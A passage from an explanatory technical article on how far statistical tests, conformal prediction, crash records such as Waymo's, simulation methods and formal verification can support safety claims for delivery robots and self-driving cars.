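where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The next margin aims for a miss rate of αₜ₊₁ on the recorded errors. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it.

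If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss. This keeps αₜ from falling much further, so the number of misses in T steps is at most

αT + (α + γ)/γ,

or 0.1T + 21 with these settings. The limit holds for any sequence of events, and over a long period the miss rate approaches 10%.

The misses can still occur in a row. Suppose the robot spends 1,000 steps on a quiet street without a miss. αₜ rises to 0.6, so the margin covers only about 40% of the recorded errors. If the robot then enters a crowded market, it could miss 134 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. At ten steps per second, the margin would be too small for more than 13 seconds, although the average miss rate over the whole run would be only 11.8%. In practice, ordinary variation would usually cause some misses before the margin shrank this far, but the guarantee does not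 rule this sequence out.

An infinite margin is also of little use to a planner, because it leaves the robot nowhere to go. The method requires the true outcome of each prediction, which for a five-second forecast is not known until five seconds later.

### A comparison on simulated cars

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compared three conformal methods for collision warning. One simulated car drove along a hallway using 21 laser distance readings, and another raced among other vehicles. A neural network predicted how close each car would come to an obstacle over the next five steps. The conformal methods added a margin for prediction error, with a 90% coverage target.

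Besides ordinary and adaptive conformal prediction, the study tested a robust version that assumes a limit on the shift, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). The limit must be below the target miss rate of 0.10, and the amount of calibration data restricted it further, to 0.08 for the hallway car and 0.03 for the race car.

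| Conditions | Measured shift | Allowed shift | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, as in training | 0.142 | 0.08 | 92% | 41% |
| Hallway, five laser readings missing | 0.209 | 0.08 | 88% | 37% |
| Hallway, most sensor noise | 0.243 | 0.08 | 72% | 37% |
| Race track, as in training | 0.159 | 0.03 | 83% | 52% |
| Race track, up to five other cars | 0.454 | 0.03 | 64% | 39% |

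The measured shift exceeded the limit even when conditions matched those in training. Coverage reached 90% in only 3 of 36 reported results, which span both methods and all conditions, with and without retraining the predictor.

Part of the measured shift under training conditions may be estimation error, because the hallway car had only about 61 calibration runs and the race car had 10. The calibration data also contained only one moment from each run, while the cars made predictions throughout their runs.

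The robust method's coverage of 41%, compared with 92% for the ordinary method, needs another explanation. With the same calibration data and target, a robust margin should be at least as large as an ordinary one and therefore cover at least as many errors. The lower coverage suggests a problem with the implementation or the calibration data. These results are therefore poor evidence against robust conformal prediction in general, although the measured shifts show how hard it is to justify a small limit on the shift.

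Adaptive conformal prediction kept its average coverage within the theoretical range in both simulations. But with five laser readings missing, it warned of only 56% of the hallway car's safety violations, no better than the ordinary method. The predictor was worst at the corners, so average coverage could look acceptable while the monitor missed many dangerous moments. Retraining the predictor on its largest errors raised the share of violations detected to 94%, but the share of warnings that were correct fell from 92% to 76%.

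### Shift caused by the robot itself

A robot can also change its own environment distribution. Suppose the delivery company records how pedestrians move around a robot that keeps one metre away, then reduces the margin to 0.6 metres. People may step aside sooner or stop to let the robot pass, so the errors recorded with the old margin no longer represent what will happen. Retraining the policy can have the same effect.

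The guarantee for the warning system by Feldman and colleagues covers unsafe states that the original controller reaches, so it no longer applies once the warnings change the robot's path. They also advise starting the recorded runs from states that match those expected in deployment.

The method of Cherenson and Panagou allows for this effect in teams of robots. It requires a known sensitivity κ, which limits how much a change of margin can increase the error in an otherwise identical mission. For a single type of robot, each update works as follows:

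1. Run a batch of missions with the current margin r₀ and record one error score per mission.
2. Use the exact binomial rule to find the margin q that would be large enough if the robots' behaviour did not change.
3. Choose a new margin r that satisfies r ≥ q + κ|r − r₀|.
4. Repeat with new missions under the new margin.

Suppose the current margin is 1 metre, q is 0.6 metres and κ is 0.5. Moving straight to 0.6 metres could increase errors by up to 0.2 metres, so a 0.6-metre margin might be too small. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition is about 0.73 metres. After another batch of missions, the company could reduce it further.

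If κ is 10, the first update can reduce the margin only to about 0.96 metres. If κ is 1 or more, the condition can never justify increasing a margin that has proved too small. When no margin qualifies, the method returns to a conservative starting margin, which the researchers assume already gives the required coverage.

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method only in simulation. For drones carrying a shared load, they derived sensitivities of about 0.11 and 0.32 from the control equations and known limits on the forces. For a formation of ground robots and drones, they used values of 9.4 and 10.3 without giving a derivation. The formation test ran 300 missions before each of ten updates, and coverage stayed above the 90% target for both types of robot. When they set κ to zero, ignoring the shift, coverage fell below 90% and more robots collided with obstacles. Calibrating each robot separately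 also brought coverage below the target for the drones, because it ignored how changes to one robot's margin affected the others.

The delivery company has no control equations for pedestrians. It could measure how people react to different margins, but κ must hold in almost every encounter, which an average over past encounters cannot establish. It would be simpler to choose a new margin, keep it fixed and record fresh encounters with it. If the margin is large enough in all of 29 independent encounters, the company can claim at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, without knowing κ. The claim holds only while people keep reacting to the robot in the same way, and they may grow bolder as they get used to it.

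## How many trials a very low failure rate needs

Claiming 90% coverage takes only 29 successful encounters. The company would need about three million deliveries without an injury to claim that its robot injures someone in fewer than one delivery in a million.

### The rule of three

After n independent trials without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound is the failure rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

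n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table shows how many trials are needed to rule out each failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
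| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | about 630,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

Allowing a single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half. Before they start, the testers also have to decide how many failures to allow, because extending the test after a failure would give an unreliable robot a second chance to pass.

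A test that allows no failures often rejects robots that meet the required limit. A robot whose true failure rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1/58 of the limit. Allowing two failures roughly doubles the length of the test and raises the first robot's chance of passing from 22% to 39%.

Long tests are easier to run in simulation, but the number of trials still limits how low the bound can go. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per noise condition. Even a policy that never failed in that many episodes would get an upper bound on its failure rate of only about 1 in 2,200.

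### The rates that safety standards require

Safety standards usually limit the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. If these failures occur independently at a constant rate, the rule of three also applies to hours, so after T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. The limits below come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for functions in frequent or continuous use, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners.

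| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one robot running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 or PL d | 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 or PL e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 |
| Airliner | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made PL d the default for their safety functions. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,500 years of testing to show that its failure rate is within the PL d limit. The delivery company's 200 half-hour test runs total 100 hours.

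Manufacturers meet these standards by calculating the failure rate from the known failure rates of components such as relays and sensors, rather than by running robots for centuries. They control software faults by following prescribed design and checking procedures. The calculated rate therefore describes random hardware faults in a specific function, such as an emergency stop. Component data can't be used to calculate how often a neural network will misjudge where a child will run.

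### Two arguments from 1993

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that black-box testing of software cannot establish failure rates below about one per ten million hours. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testing would take 34 years to support a rate of one per billion hours.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this much testing by combining several less reliable programs. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that this result depends on the independence assumption, and that showing joint failures are so rare takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails so rarely. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already compared 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often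 than independence would predict. A learned policy and a collision detector that share a camera can't be assumed to fail independently either.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year with Bayesian statistics. Suppose an analyst begins with a flat prior over failure rates, and the system then runs for T hours without failing. The posterior density for the rate λ is T × exp(−λT), and the probability of surviving another T hours is

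∫ exp(−λT) × T exp(−λT) dλ = ½.

After a billion hours without failure, a system would have only a 50% chance of surviving the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good design methods, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof, and judged that none of them could justify claims of such low failure rates when testing alone could not.

Neither argument rules out more modest claims for a large fleet. Ten thousand robots running continuously accumulate three million hours in less than two weeks, but a company with that many robots at work has already exposed the public to them.

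### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

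A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. This is the minimum requirement because it allows no deaths. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so they would pass only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer than human drivers.

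By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. Two fatal crashes involving its cars fall within those miles. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three by late August, none of them judged to be Waymo's fault. One of the three happened in Dallas in August, after the mileage count ended, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

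The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The human rates come from Waymo's benchmarks for the same areas, except for the death rate, which is the national rate from 2013. The last column is the exact 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, which is treated as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
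|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 20% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 22% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 14% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 24% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 34% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |
| Death | 2 | about 3 | 213% |

Waymo's driving record is long enough to bound the rates of injuries, and even serious injuries, well below the human rates. For deaths, the bound is still about twice the human rate. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 578 million miles to bring the bound below 1.09 per 100 million miles. The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles to test one.

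Two fatal crashes are so few that whether Waymo looks safer than human drivers depends on when someone calculates the rate. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the researcher Matthew Raifman, who divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two fatal crashes and found a worse rate than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. By June 2026, the same two crashes worked out to one per 136 million miles. The comparison also mixes units. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national figures count the death once against the miles of both cars, but a count of crashes involving Waymo counts the crash against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo raises this objection to similar comparisons and is right that they make a small fleet look worse.

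Independent evidence supports the injury results, though over a shorter distance. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where a small sample showed 4% more. Waymo's own comparison adjusts the human injury rate upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower.

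No such calculation is possible for most of Waymo's competitors. IIHS notes that American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. In China, the operator Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government releases no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

All these bounds treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but not for a fault that affects the whole fleet. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan at once, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A hundred million uneventful miles beforehand are weak evidence about the risk of such a fault, because the fleet may have met the triggering conditions only once. The bounds also apply only to the kind of driving in the data used to calculate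 them. Waymo's comparisons exclude freeways, and its cities have little snow.

### When the software changes during the test

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software versions, and a new version could be better or worse than the old ones. Phil Koopman, an engineer quoted by Zipper, suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics.

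Pooled data measure the service's average record, but they can hide a recent change. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If an update had doubled the injury crash rate in June, the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71 injury crashes per million miles.

Resetting the count for each new version is practical for some outcomes. One month without a serious-injury crash gives an upper bound of about 0.18 such crashes per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. For deaths, a new version would have to drive 275 million miles without one, which would take 16 months. A company that updates its software more often than that cannot bound the death rate of a single version this way. It has to assume that each version is at least as safe as the last and support that assumption with other tests.

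### Making rare failures common in simulation

Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for it. If situation x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] over the runs that failed.

Suppose the delivery robot hits someone only when a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. A cyclist does this in one delivery in 10,000, and the robot hits the cyclist in 1% of those cases, so its collision rate is one in a million. The company puts the cyclist into every simulated run and gives each collision a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs it should see about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs for the same precision. Feng, Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a learned version of this approach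 made simulated tests of self-driving cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The company must know how often the cyclist appears. If it has seen one such cyclist in 10,000 real deliveries, the true frequency could be as high as 4.7 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would make the collision rate almost five times the company's estimate. The 10,000 runs also provide no evidence about collisions without a cyclist. Bounding the rate of those collisions at one in a million takes another three million ordinary runs, unless the company can argue that such collisions do not happen.

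Splitting avoids choosing the dangerous situations by hand. The simulator runs normally until the robot comes unusually close to a person, saves that moment, and restarts from it many times with new random events. If the robot comes within a metre in 1% of runs, within 30 centimetres in 1% of the restarts, and makes contact in 1% of the next set, the collision rate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million.

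Three stages of 10,000 runs are enough for a rough estimate. Splitting works if collisions develop gradually. If the robot's camera fails and the robot drives straight into someone, there may be no earlier stage to save, and splitting will find such collisions no faster than ordinary simulation.

Both methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator. In their work on simulated rollouts, Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator represents the real robot's behaviour exactly, which is hardest to check for very rare failures. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its system avoided all of them in simulation when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover crashes that human drivers have had, so they do not include new kinds of harm, such as the 2023 accident in San Francisco in which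 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over.

### Searching for failures

A search program can look for failures by changing the scene step by step to bring the robot closer to a collision. This often finds problems that random testing would take years to reach, and engineers can then fix them, but it does not measure how common they are. If the program finds 50 collisions in 1,000 simulated scenes, the failure rate on real streets could still be one in a thousand or one in a billion, because the program steered those scenes toward collisions. Finding no failures does not give a bound either, because the program may have looked in the wrong places.

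Accident reports can similarly show engineers what to work on. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the mistakes Waymo may have made involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Estimating the rate of such mistakes also requires the mileage for the same period, which Understanding AI could only estimate as at least 100 million miles.

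To turn a discovered failure into a failure rate, the company needs to know how often the cause of that failure occurs in normal use. Fixing the failure creates a new policy, which may fail in different ways.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, so the company could estimate the collision rate from them. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians the robot came within 50 centimetres 100 times and within 30 centimetres 10 times. If the count keeps falling tenfold for every 20 centimetres, the robot will make contact about three times in a million encounters. If the count instead falls along a straight line, it reaches zero at about 28 centimetres, and the robot never touches anyone. Both curves fit the two observations exactly. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives reasons to prefer some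 curves over others, but it still assumes that collisions continue the pattern of near misses. They may not, because a robot that has not detected a person does not brake.

Waymo's record shows the risk of extending results from one level of harm to another. Its rate of crashes with serious injury or death is about 95% below the human benchmark. If its death rate were also 95% below the national rate, we would expect about 0.15 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and the probability of two or more would be about 1%. Adjusting for crashes with several vehicles raises this probability to about 3%. National rates are a rough guide to city streets, but there is a plausible reason why deaths may not have fallen as much. In both fatal crashes, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, and better driving by the Waymo may do less to prevent such crashes.

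### Conservative Bayesian inference

The company may have reasons to trust its robot before testing, such as a careful design or a good record for earlier models. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior distribution, and for very low failure rates the answer can depend heavily on parts of that prior that nobody can justify. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, in which the analyst states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

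In the simplest case, the analyst believes with probability θ that the robot never fails in the way that matters. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability just above the rate p that the company wants to rule out, because such a robot is the hardest to tell from a perfect one. After n trials without a failure,

P(failure rate ≤ p) ≥ θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

| Prior belief that the robot never fails | Failure-free trials for 95% probability that the rate is at most 1 in a million |
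|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

If the company is 50% sure beforehand that the policy never fails, it needs almost as many failure-free trials as the rule of three requires. If it is 90% sure, it needs a quarter as many. If it is 95% sure, it needs none, because it already has the 95% confidence that the trials were meant to provide.

Few people would believe that a learned policy never fails, but an analyst can state 90% confidence, before testing, that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million. The analyst then needs about 830,000 failure-free trials to claim a rate of at most 1 in a million with 95% confidence. More trials would never raise the guaranteed confidence in the 1 in 10 million rate above 90%, because the least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above that rate, and even a very long test may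 not distinguish two rates that close together.

The method identifies the missing evidence but does not provide it. Mathematical proof and thorough inspection might justify 90% confidence in a short emergency-stop program. For a neural network that steers from camera images, the main evidence is usually its test record, and the analyst cannot count those tests in both the prior and n.

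## What a valid bound leaves out of a safety claim

Even if the delivery robot's 4.5% bound is true and every future site comes from the distribution the testers sampled, the robot could fail every customer whose entrance has a high step, or knock someone over on its way to a successful delivery.

### Groups hidden by the average

If the overall failure rate is at most ε, the failure rate in a group that makes up a share π of sites can be as high as ε/π, or 100% if π is no larger than ε. *SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) proves the corresponding limit for conformal prediction and shows that no tighter limit follows from the overall guarantee alone.

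| Group's share of sites | Highest failure rate in the group, given 4.5% overall | Random sites needed to include about 59 from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2,950 |
| 4.5% | 100% | 1,310 |
| 10% | 45% | 590 |
| 25% | 18% | 236 |
| 50% | 9% | 118 |

At 95% confidence, 59 sites without a failure rule out a 5% failure rate in the group. If the customer list shows which sites belong to the group, the testers can sample 59 sites directly from it and avoid most of the testing in the last column. Ten groups would then take 590 sites, or 1,040 if the company wants 95% confidence in all ten bounds together. The testers have to name the groups before they see the results, because a search through the failures will nearly always find some group that looks bad.

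Looser formulas need more examples to give each group its own bound. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) sought a separate 10% error limit, at 90% confidence, for each of eight kinds of request to a software assistant. Only the largest group, with 167 examples, got a guarantee, and the paper estimates that each group needs about 120. With fewer than about 115 examples, Hoeffding's margin alone exceeds 10%, so it cannot guarantee the limit even if there are no errors. For a rule fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound needs only 22 examples without an error.

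Large gaps between groups do occur. Akhtar and Tanveer studied image classifiers that use one model for easy images and several for hard ones. Across ten datasets, the prediction sets contained the right label 90% of the time overall, as intended, but only 62% of the time on the worse of the two routes. Calibrating each route separately raised the 62% to 89% and made the average set about a sixth larger. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a program silences hospital alarms that it classifies as false, with a limit on the share of silenced alarms that may be genuine. The program met a 5% limit overall in all three repetitions, but exceeded it for one group of alarms in two of them. The repetitions shared some of the same alarms, so they are not independent.

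That paper points out that it would be easy to never silence alarms in the problem group, but hard to certify such a small group. Similarly, the delivery company could send a person instead of a robot to the sites with high steps, if it can recognise them.

### Many deliveries and many robots

A delivery robot with a 1% chance of failure per run has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 independent runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.866). The chance can be lower if the failures are not independent. For example, if the robot always fails at 1% of addresses and never fails at the rest, a randomly chosen customer who orders 200 times has a 1% chance of receiving no parcels and a 99% chance of receiving all of them. The expected number of failures is two in both cases.

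Suppose the company has 100 robots that each make 20 deliveries a day, or 730,000 a year between them. At one injury per million deliveries, the fleet has a 52% chance of injuring someone within a year. To keep that chance below 5%, the injury rate must be below about 1 in 14 million. To demonstrate such a rate, the fleet would have to make about 43 million deliveries without an injury, which would take 58 years.

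A shared fault can make the robots fail together. If each of the 100 robots breaks down on 1% of days, independently of the others, ten or more will break down on the same day less than once in ten million days. If they all depend on one server that fails on 1% of days, each robot has the same breakdown rate, but all 100 stop at once. A test lasting seven days would miss the server fault about 93% of the time.

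The Wuhan stoppage described earlier was a failure of this kind. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" for stopping more than 100 robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, traces the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud servers. Each car followed its standard fallback and stopped where it was, even on a busy ring road. Stopping may be sensible for one faulty car on a side street, so a test of single cars could have counted it as a success.

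San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 overloaded a different shared resource, the remote staff who help Waymo's cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes cars that stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for help because too many needed it at once. The cars made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and people had to remove about 60 cars by hand.

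### What the score leaves out

One of those cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A count of crashes and injuries would not include that delay, however many miles the company drove. Similarly, if the delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp while waiting for the customer, the testers still record a success because the parcel arrives. More trials would tighten the bound on failed deliveries, but the testers still wouldn't know how often the robot blocks the ramp.

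Even when the score includes every kind of harm, a failure count gives them all equal weight. Suppose two robots each fail in 2% of deliveries. The first robot's failures are all late deliveries, which cost the company $20 each. The second robot's failures are the same, except that one in a thousand is a collision that costs $1 million. The average cost of failure is $0.40 per delivery for the first robot and $20.40 for the second. A test with four failures would include a collision only about 0.4% of the time, so the two robots would usually look the same.

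Errors in scoring also carry over to the bound. If a program scoring the videos detects only 80% of real failures, a 4.5% bound on the failures it reports becomes a 5.6% bound on real ones. The company has to measure the 80% by having people check a sample of runs. Wan and colleagues warn that a learned judge's reliability depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data, so the company should repeat the check when the robot starts work in a new kind of place.

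### People who choose the environment

Testing a robot at randomly drawn sites does not account for people who want it to fail. Suppose a thief discovers that the robot stops and unlocks its lid when someone holds a cone in front of its camera. Nobody did this at any of the 200 test sites, and the thief can repeat the trick at any site.

If attackers interfere with a share a of deliveries and always succeed, the overall failure rate can rise to

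a + (1 − a) × 4.5%,

which is 5.5% when they target 1% of deliveries and 14% when they target 10%. The company cannot estimate a from the test, and a may rise quickly once a trick becomes known.

Deliberately chosen inputs can make language models fail much more often. According to figures cited in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), leading models without a dedicated monitor failed to detect about 12% of requests outside their intended use, and about 71% when someone had rewritten the requests to deceive them. The paper's caregiver robot example assumes that the check on operating conditions succeeds 90% of the time, but only when nobody is trying to defeat it.

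### The next version

The 4.5% bound applies only to the exact version of the policy that the testers ran, and testing an updated version at 200 new sites would take as much work as the original test.

After a small change, the company may be able to reuse some of the old evidence. Suppose it replays the sensor recordings from 3,000 randomly drawn deliveries through the new version, which gives commands identical to the old version's in all but 15. The exact 95% upper bound on the share of deliveries the update affects is about 0.8%. Even if the new version fails in every affected delivery, its failure rate is at most 4.5% + 0.8% = 5.3%. The company can be only 90% confident in this total, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

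The comparison works only if each version always responds the same way to the same inputs and the recordings contain everything the policy uses. It would rarely help after full retraining, which tends to change almost every command slightly.

### Worst-case guarantees from a model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case a model allows, including cases too rare to turn up in testing. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It calculates every state the robot could reach at the next step, given the permitted disturbances, and repeats this for each later step. If these sets never overlap the unsafe states, the robot is safe in the model over the steps calculated.

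A barrier function gives each state a safety margin, and the proof shows that the controller never lets the margin fall below zero. For a robot approaching a stationary obstacle, the margin could be

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the robot's speed and b is its braking deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the controller always brakes before h reaches zero, the robot never hits the obstacle, whatever its initial distance and speed, as long as h was positive at the start. A thief who places obstacles in its path cannot cause a collision either, provided that each one appears while h is still positive.

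The proof fails if the model is wrong. On wet leaves the deceleration may be only half as large, and the robot then needs 1.5 metres to stop. If the camera misses the obstacle, the controller has no correct value of d.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* why learned perception is particularly hard to model. Simple physical models of cameras and laser scanners leave out effects such as reflected beams. A neural network could generate more realistic sensor data, but proofs about every pixel over many control steps quickly become too large to compute, and nobody knows whether the generated data match reality.

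Formal methods also tend to be cautious. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model broad enough to include every unusual situation may classify many safe states as unsafe. A buyer who receives only a sealed program usually cannot attempt a formal proof.

### Combining proofs with test data

Geng and colleagues use statistics for perception and proof for the rest of the robot. They demonstrated the method on a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, that steers through a corner using 21 laser distance readings:

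1. They simulated 4,000 runs and recorded how far the car's estimate of its position and heading was from the truth.
2. They used 1,000 runs to divide the track into regions, because the errors were much larger near the corner.
3. They used another 1,000 runs to compute a conformal error bound for each region, with a 95% target for the whole run.
4. They ran a reachability analysis over five seconds of driving, allowing any perception error within those bounds and any starting position in a box of 0.2 by 1 metres.

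With the finest division of the track, the car stayed at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls in every case the analysis allowed. The errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5% of the 2,000 held-out runs. The calculation took 212 hours and assumes that the tyres never slip.

The 95% target leaves up to 5% of runs unprotected. If the car hit no wall in any of the 2,000 test runs, those runs alone would give an exact 95% confidence upper bound of 0.15% on its crash rate in the simulator. The combined method is more useful for finding the source of the risk. As long as the model of the car is right, only an unusually large perception error can cause a crash, so engineers know what to improve.

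Other researchers divide the work differently. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal bounds to the robot's unknown dynamics. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) verifies a safety filter only where the robot is expected to judge a pedestrian's behaviour reliably. In simulation, this filter intervened less often than one certified by ordinary conformal prediction.

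He and colleagues propose proving safety in the scenarios that formal methods can handle and testing the rest. Suppose the company can prove that its robot never injures anyone in the 90% of deliveries with no moving people nearby. To show an overall injury rate below one in a million, it must show a rate below 1 in 100,000 in the other 10%. That takes about 300,000 injury-free deliveries, all drawn from that 10%, instead of three million.

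The calculation also adds allowances for errors in the assumed mix of scenarios and for differences between the robot's behaviour in testing and in use. The confidence level covers only the error from testing a limited number of scenarios, not these other two sources of error.

### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

Defenders of statistical guarantees compare them with what engineers would otherwise report, usually a success rate alone. Vincent and colleagues argue that such rates are often hard to interpret because they come from so few runs. In earlier work on simulated rollouts, they describe their bounds as guarantees and say that users can treat the bounds as a safety certification of a finished design.

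He and colleagues consider it impractical to prove a complex robot safe in every scenario, and inadequate to test it without a provable bound. They argue that developers should instead prove that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold, then lower the threshold as the robot improves.

Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises the computer scientist Ben Recht's objections to the emphasis on guarantees in conformal prediction. He argues that coverage averaged over all cases is often not what a decision-maker needs, that acting on a prediction can change the conditions the guarantee assumes, and that researchers pay too much attention to coverage and too little to whether the intervals are narrow enough to use. He adds that if people can correct a bad decision later, it hardly matters whether the interval was right. This last argument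 applies better to errors that are easy to correct, such as a misplaced parcel, than to collisions.

Hullman accepts the limitations but replies that judging a method requires studying how people use it. A doctor who sees several possible diagnoses may consider one that a single prediction would have left out. A reader of the post pointed to a preregistered trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The trial supports showing people conformal sets, but it did not test whether the word "guarantee" makes people overconfident.

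In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, John Cherian defends conformal prediction but gives less weight to its exact guarantee. With 100 calibration runs and a 90% target, the conformal correction raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%, a small change compared with the variation between calibration sets. Cherian therefore attributes most of the method's value to testing on held-out data and choosing a good error score.

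*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists mistakes found in applied papers, beginning with the belief that the stated probability applies to each individual patient. The list does not show how common the mistakes are.

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* reports that nearly all work on predicting people's movements allows a failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000, while safety-critical uses need less than 1 in 100 million. A bound 100,000 times too high may be mathematically correct, but calling it a safety guarantee would mislead most readers.

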